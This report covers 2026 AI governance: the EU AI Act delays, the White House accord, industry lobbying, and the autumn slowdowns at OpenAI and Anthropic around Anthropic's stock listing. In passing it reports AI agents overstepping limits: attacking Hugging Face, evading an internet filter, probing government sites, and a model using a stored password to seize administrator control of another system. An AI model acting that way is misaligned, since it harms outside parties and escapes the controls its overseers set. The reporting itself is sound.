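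The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, agreeing to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent board committee review the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire the auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, four months after signing (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

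The FTC's inquiry could be more forceful because the agency can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. By September its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices under consumer protection law that long predates ChatGPT.

### Legislative speed

The EU took almost 38 months to turn the Commission's proposal into law, and more than 25 months then passed before the Commission could fine the developer of a general-purpose model. The EU chose the second delay to give companies and regulators time to prepare, but it was longer than some products lasted. OpenAI launched GPT-4o a month before the EU adopted the Act, and removed it from ChatGPT more than five months before the fines became possible.

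European legislators can work faster than this. They passed the postponement in about eight months and published it nine days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Delaying a duty is easier than designing one, but the same law included the ban on sexual images, so legislators can also act quickly to pass a narrow rule against an obvious harm.

Congressional committees compete for control of AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January 2027, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Slow procedure explains only part of the American record. Trump took one day to revoke Biden's order, and his administration opposed new duties on developers because it thought they would hold back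 innovation. A faster Congress would not necessarily have changed that decision not to regulate.

### Missing information and missing staff

A government can't easily write or apply rules for a model it has not seen. In spring 2026 the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model but had no power to demand it. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic brought slower progress, according to The Decoder. In late May Commission officials were due to visit San Francisco to ask for more information (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August (IAPP). For about four months, European regulators' knowledge of the model therefore depended largely on what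 Anthropic chose to tell them.

The new powers have reduced this problem but not removed it. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had and how many had affected Europe. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to develop the ability to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

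A legal right to documents is of little use without people who can understand them. The evidence that governments lack such people is more limited. The late national authorities are one sign of a shortage, although an authority can also be late because it lacks money or political support. In the United States, an expert told researchers in early 2024 that technology companies had sometimes broken old rules for ten years because enforcement officials did not understand the technology and lacked the capacity to apply the rules to it. Another said some government posts exist only if an outside organisation pays for them. Companies can fund such posts, which eases the shortage but gives industry another way to influence officials.

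### Seventeen interviews about industry influence

Both of those experts took part in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues that provides the most direct evidence on industry influence. The study is about regulatory capture, meaning a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes lobbying that leads to a good law and bad laws that industry had no part in.

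The researchers held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, and to people from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

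| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards certain risks, or offering company policies as a model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research centres and supplying computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models or publicising only flattering examples |
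| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives or to engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing coverage that in turn influences policymakers |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but they were worried about where it was going. Most feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

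The counts show what experts considered important but don't measure how much any channel changed a law. The sample is small, the list may have prompted some answers, and the interviews took place before nearly all the federal actions described above. Other figures the researchers cite support the general picture. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry.

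The study also has much less evidence about influence over a law's timing than over its content. Only one interviewee mentioned deliberate obstruction, suggesting that some companies might be slowing down the bodies that write AI standards. Two years later, the EU gave late standards as one of its official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. That makes the remark worth following up, but standards bodies are often slow even when nobody obstructs them.

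Industry does not always win. Trade groups wanted Congress to override state laws, but 99 senators voted against this. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

### Rivalry between countries

The Trump administration's main stated reason for avoiding regulation is that the United States must win an AI race, particularly against China. According to one of Wei's interviewees, companies regularly make the same argument to policymakers, saying that rules would make the country lose an "AI arms race". An official who cites China may have formed that view independently or heard it from a lobbyist, so it is hard to separate fear of a rival country from industry influence.

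Europe has a smaller version of this. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. European lobbyists argued that regulating local companies less strictly served the national interest.

Fear of foreign rivals seems to delay rules about how developers test their models but speed up rules about who may use them. The US administration rejected compulsory testing, but in June 2026 it barred people without US citizenship from using Mythos and Fable 5. The Commission has tried to reduce the competitive pressure by seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but it had not persuaded Trump by November.

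### When waiting is right

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* defends the cautious approach to regulation in 2023 and 2024 with two arguments. The first, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. The second, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks, so the company supported laws requiring developers to disclose their procedures and report incidents.

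The AI Act partly supports his view. The 2021 draft had no category that suited ChatGPT, and the final version set deadlines for duties on high-risk systems even though those duties depended on unfinished standards. If the EU had adopted the draft quickly, it would have had to amend it almost at once.

Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms may welcome strict regulation, such as licensing, because it keeps newcomers out. OpenAI supported licences for powerful models in 2023, and Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain a regulatory "moat". The danger is real for small developers but probably minor for those at the frontier. As one of Wei's interviewees pointed out, a company that can pay a billion dollars to train a model can also afford to comply.

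Waiting makes sense if a government uses the time to learn. California and the EU have begun to learn by requiring reports. Washington has arranged to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, but the companies take part voluntarily. The administration has also opposed state laws that would produce much of the same information.

### When rules arrive after practice has set

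By the time a government acts, companies and their customers may already depend on the practices it wants to change. The expert who described ten years of broken rules said that each further year "normalizes the lack of enforcement", and that companies had since built systems that could not accommodate the old protections.

Laws that come late also tend to copy what companies already do. In 2024 some of Wei's interviewees worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments would "essentially set the agenda for regulation". In 2026 CSIS compared nine proposals, laws and voluntary frameworks and found the same four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. The strictest American bills had failed, while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. New York's legislators, for example,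 dropped compulsory outside evaluations after fierce opposition. Companies may simply have found sensible measures first, but laws that copy their frameworks, as California's does, also leave them the same discretion.

The EU's 16-month postponement gives more companies the chance to launch high-risk systems before the duties begin. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by then falls under the duties only if its maker later changes the design significantly. Suppose two firms sell nearly identical software to private employers for ranking job applicants, one launching in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The second must meet all the duties from its first day, while the first can avoid them for as long as it leaves the design largely alone. Late rules can therefore protect incumbents too, and here they also discourage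 the first firm from improving its product.

### Fast governments and companies that asked for rules

Governments are much slower at creating new powers than at using the ones they have. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and the federal government issued its export control directive three days later. According to Fortune, the directive effectively took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen their security. The government could act within days because it already had the power to control exports. New Mexico and California likewise used older laws against Meta and OpenAI.

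Acting quickly is risky when officials have wide discretion and no published standard. The Pentagon also took only days to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal court later found that it had acted unlawfully under one of the two statutes it used. A developer facing a sudden ban needs to know what it did wrong and how to fix it, which it cannot learn from an unpublished framework for reviewing models.

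Some companies have asked for binding rules. Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough, and proposes treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Outside experts would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. This proposal goes well beyond the framework Anthropic proposed to legislators in 2025, which was among the lightest that CSIS compared and the only one without security measures.

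Such requests deserve some scepticism. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private. The former congressional staffer they interviewed said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to bear the same cost. A law passed for that reason can still serve the public if the practice is good. In the earlier example of two firms that both rush their tests, a rule requiring four weeks of testing would leave both better off. Amodei's proposal would need an act of Congress, and he worries that even the measures governments are now taking are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

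## The slowdowns of autumn 2026 and Anthropic's stock market listing

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release within weeks, and Anthropic put off training its next one. No law required either delay. Rivals were releasing models at the time, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. The delays show that competition does not always override caution. But they were short or had no fixed length, and both companies had released major new models that September.

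### From the first essay to the second

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. According to a Swedish report, Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei, and AI shares fell sharply. Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right", while Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators.

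OpenAI had already interrupted its training that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

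| 2026 | Restraint | Release or sale |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | |
| 3 September | | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 25–28 September | OpenAI pauses more training and withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| Mid-October to 18 November | | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
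| 26 October | Anthropic discloses a training delay | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. The company said his call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, for which today's safeguards would not be enough. That is consistent with the essay, but it also means the slowdown did not apply to anything Anthropic was ready to sell.

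Some employees wanted more. The researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic on 8 September, writing that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Axios reported on employees' fears on 24 November, five days after the listing.

OpenAI had also planned to list its shares. Altman ruled this out for 2026 as "ill-advised" amid the concerns about safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that it wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first.

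### What Anthropic told investors

Before offering shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October and wrote in it that its success depended largely on "our ability to continue to develop the most advanced and capable AI models", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

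Anthropic reported in its filing that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers could leave at any time because they had no long-term contract (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). Growth had also slowed, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Anthropic warned that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that did not take similar precautions.

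A hypothetical example shows how rivals raise the cost of a delay. A company earns $1.3 billion a week, about Anthropic's weekly rate in the third quarter, and its next model would raise that by half. If all its customers wait, a six-week delay costs it $3.9 billion in postponed growth. If a tenth of them move to a rival's newer model and stay for a year, it loses another $6.8 billion.

Anthropic must also pay for computing capacity whether or not it has a new model to run. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that the company has to book much of this capacity years ahead, before it knows what customers will need. Press estimates of the total vary widely, mainly because they count different contracts.

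| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least $417 billion | Payments Anthropic owes regardless of business conditions |
| At least $518 billion | Commitments over ten years, about 80% of them fixed |
| Up to $807 billion | All the contracts, including conditional and cancellable ones |

The first two figures agree, since 80% of $518 billion is $414 billion. (The second is a Reuters figure reported in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026).) Spread evenly over ten years, the fixed part would come to about $4.8 billion every six weeks. During a training delay, Anthropic can still use the same computers to serve customers or do safety research, so not all of that money is wasted. But the bills make it harder to go without the revenue a new model would bring.

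Anthropic could still afford a six-week delay. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing brought in another $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised by going public. A much longer delay, or one that drove away several large customers, would be harder to afford.

### How far to trust a prospectus

Investors who buy shares under a registration statement can sue over a material misstatement or omission in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors can also sue for fraud over a false claim in an essay, particularly once the company's shares are trading, but they must show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about it. Amodei's second essay therefore carried some legal risk, though less than the prospectus.

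This liability gives companies a reason to warn about everything. Jay Ritter, a specialist in listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The warning that safety measures "could" slow Anthropic down is weak evidence that they have done so, because it would protect the company even if the measures cost it nothing. A statement about something that has already happened is much better evidence, and the prospectus contained one. Anthropic said it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.)

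Anthropic's prospectus described the delay to investors as a financial risk, since pauses could postpone revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Five weeks later, Amodei announced a delay, almost certainly the same one, and presented it as a contribution to safety. It is likely that a delay occurred, since both documents report one even though they were written for different audiences and presented it in opposite ways. The prospectus gave only security as the reason, while Amodei added alignment, meaning work to make the model behave as people intend.

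The prospectus and the essay are harder to reconcile on self-improving AI. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz concluded on his blog that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. In November Amodei wrote that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any developer to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI creates the next model without human help. Anthropic could consistently pursue a partial version and reject the full one. But if its business depends on handing ever more research to AI, it will have a strong commercial reason to set the boundary between the two as close to full automation as possible.

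### The measures of 30 November

Amodei announced the following steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The number of staff comes from Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

| Measure | Terms | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress | Neither the planned date nor the actual one |
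| A wait before research use | No new model that advances the frontier may help make future models more capable for 14 days; safety, security and alignment work is exempt | No public log of how staff use the model |
| Staff | More than 100 people moved to safety work | Little, unless staff talk |
| General releases | New frontier models held back until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse | Whether a model comes out, but not why |

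Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If the delay is exactly six weeks, Anthropic must have originally planned to start no earlier than 20 November, the day after its shares began trading.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. If that pace continued and each model advanced the frontier, the wait would take up about a third of the time before a successor arrived. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the loop would slow but not stop. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. At Anthropic's recent pace, a model would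 then usually have a successor before researchers could use it for capabilities research.

These measures went further than Anthropic had said it would go alone. In June it had offered to slow down or stop only if other leading developers verifiably did the same, arguing that a lone pause would achieve almost nothing except to change who was in the lead (Rambler's *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей*). The prospectus kept to that position. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators on its own but that the rest of its pacing plan needed the whole industry. Yet in the same filing Anthropic disclosed a delay that no rival had agreed to match. The delay was a one-off decision, so Anthropic could still say it had not promised to slow down alone. The 14-day wait is closer to a standing rule, although Amodei describes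 it as an experiment.

Anthropic's safety framework probably did not require the delay. In February, the company had dropped its promise to pause and kept narrower promises for highly capable models. In an amended prospectus, it warned that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company said in a second amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had published a system card for Mythos 5.2 in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true because the system card concerned one model, while the amendment concerned where the company's research was going.

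Anthropic had already told investors about the delay by then, so the formal finding cannot have caused it, although the company may have expected the finding. Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to wait, because its promise also depends on having a significant lead. The decision therefore seems to have rested on its leaders' judgement.

### What outsiders have confirmed

METR's review found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which supports the reason for a slowdown. But the review ended on 29 October, so it could not have tested measures announced a month later. METR's embedded team is better placed to check them.

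Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software developer critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The author accepts that a delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally risky, but is more sceptical of the 14-day rule, since Anthropic alone decides which jobs count as safety work and which as capabilities work. This objection is fair, because teaching a model to follow long instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

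A small amount of disclosure would help a lot without revealing how the model works. Anthropic could give METR the original training schedule and let it report the actual start date. Anthropic could also keep a record of when each new model finished training and which research projects used it in the following 14 days.

OpenAI's pauses are no easier to verify. The public can see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October, but most of what it knows about the paused training comes from OpenAI. The reason for withholding the model is known from press reports about internal tests.

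### Why the companies slowed down

Concern about safety fits OpenAI's decisions well, because they followed specific failures. Its agents had broken into another company's systems and evaded an internet filter, and its next model tended to exceed its authority. The timing also fits a fear of liability. California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI in September and subpoenaed it at the end of that month, when the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that does things its users have not authorised is also a bad product, so a company with no interest in the public's safety might have withheld it too. All three motives could have led to the same decision, and the public evidence cannot show which of them mattered.

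Anthropic's case is different because Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay, although the company had had incidents. According to the prospectus, a mistake in the set-up of tests gave four of its models access to real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of the models used a stored password to take administrator control of another organisation's system. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning. It had also warned investors that models might improve too quickly for it to develop adequate safeguards (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

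The threat of lawsuits probably mattered to Anthropic as well. The company told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that can't insure itself against a disaster has to bear more of the cost, which makes care profitable in the earlier example of two competing firms. However, this holds only up to the point of bankruptcy, because the owners lose no more in a larger disaster than in one just large enough to destroy the company.

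Concern for reputation explains Amodei's essay better than it explains the delay. Anthropic had disclosed the delay in October among its risks, where it would win little credit, before Amodei presented it to a wider public in November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. This is poor evidence that investors welcomed a slowdown, because MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

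Amodei also describes how reputation matters in recruiting. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it adds a mechanism to the "race to the top" that doesn't depend on customers. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is a possible example, though Altman may have had other reasons.

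To outsiders, an ordinary product delay would also look like a safety delay. Anthropic would still have had to postpone its training run if chips had arrived late or researchers had needed more time. There is no evidence that this happened, and a false explanation in the prospectus would have been dangerous. But a company can give a true reason for a delay and leave out a less flattering one.

Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. Mowshowitz thought in October that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, and the company had plenty of cash. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a comfortable lead can be more cautious. The best explanation of the six-week delay is probably that Anthropic was genuinely worried about security and had a temporary lead that let it act on that worry. This suggests that Anthropic would find a similar delay much harder if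 it fell behind. Amodei would presumably disagree, since he says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, as when it held back Mythos from February to June.

### The charge that the leaders want a cartel

Critics see a plan to shut out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that large developers with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and then keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complained that Amodei had not explained who would control the officials with the power to switch AI off. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation in October 2025, saying Anthropic had a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's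 leaders believed their own warnings.

Even if Amodei's proposal is sincere, it could hurt small rivals. The law he wants would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, and would add government testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days. A start-up far behind would be exempt, but one about to catch up would have to meet much the same requirements as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. By contrast, the measures Anthropic has imposed on itself burden nobody else and give its rivals time to catch up.

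Google used the time to release four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Prices were also falling. OpenAI had cut its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. A working cartel would have restricted supply and kept prices up, so the leading developers evidently had no such cartel that autumn.

The companies would still gain from a joint slowdown. A model that earns most of its money in its first six months does so because a better one soon replaces it. If every company released new models half as often, each could sell its models for longer and spend less on training. In the earlier example, two firms that both tested for four weeks earned 50 each, while two that both rushed earned 40 each. Customers would get a safer product from the firms that tested, but would wait longer for it. An outsider who saw only the agreement could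 not tell whether the firms had made it for safety or for the extra profit.

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back better models could be one. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court ruled that the dangers of competition could not justify restraining it. In 1969 the government sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete on pollution controls, an agreement that had slowed a safety improvement.

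Companies have legal ways to slow down. Each can decide to do so by itself, as Anthropic did with its training run, and can announce the decision in the hope that others will follow. They can also lobby together for a law, and the courts generally protect such lobbying even if the law would reduce competition. If Congress then imposed a waiting period, the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. They could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement.

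Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared limits on capability. These would carry more antitrust risk than shared safety tests, because they restrict how good competitors' products may be, while tests only require companies to check for the same dangers. Limits would also be harder to enforce, since each company would want proof that the others were not secretly training something better. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked every frontier developer to commit to never building superintelligence if that meant losing control of it. They set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement, so the commitment is easy to accept and unlikely to cause antitrust trouble, but rivals could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping it.

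A law would solve the legal problem, so the kind of law the companies seek matters. Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress, and the full 37-page text became public three days later. Tech Trenches reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy official soon said the company would revise the part about state law, and by 30 November Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. He did not name a bill or a sponsor for the waiting period.
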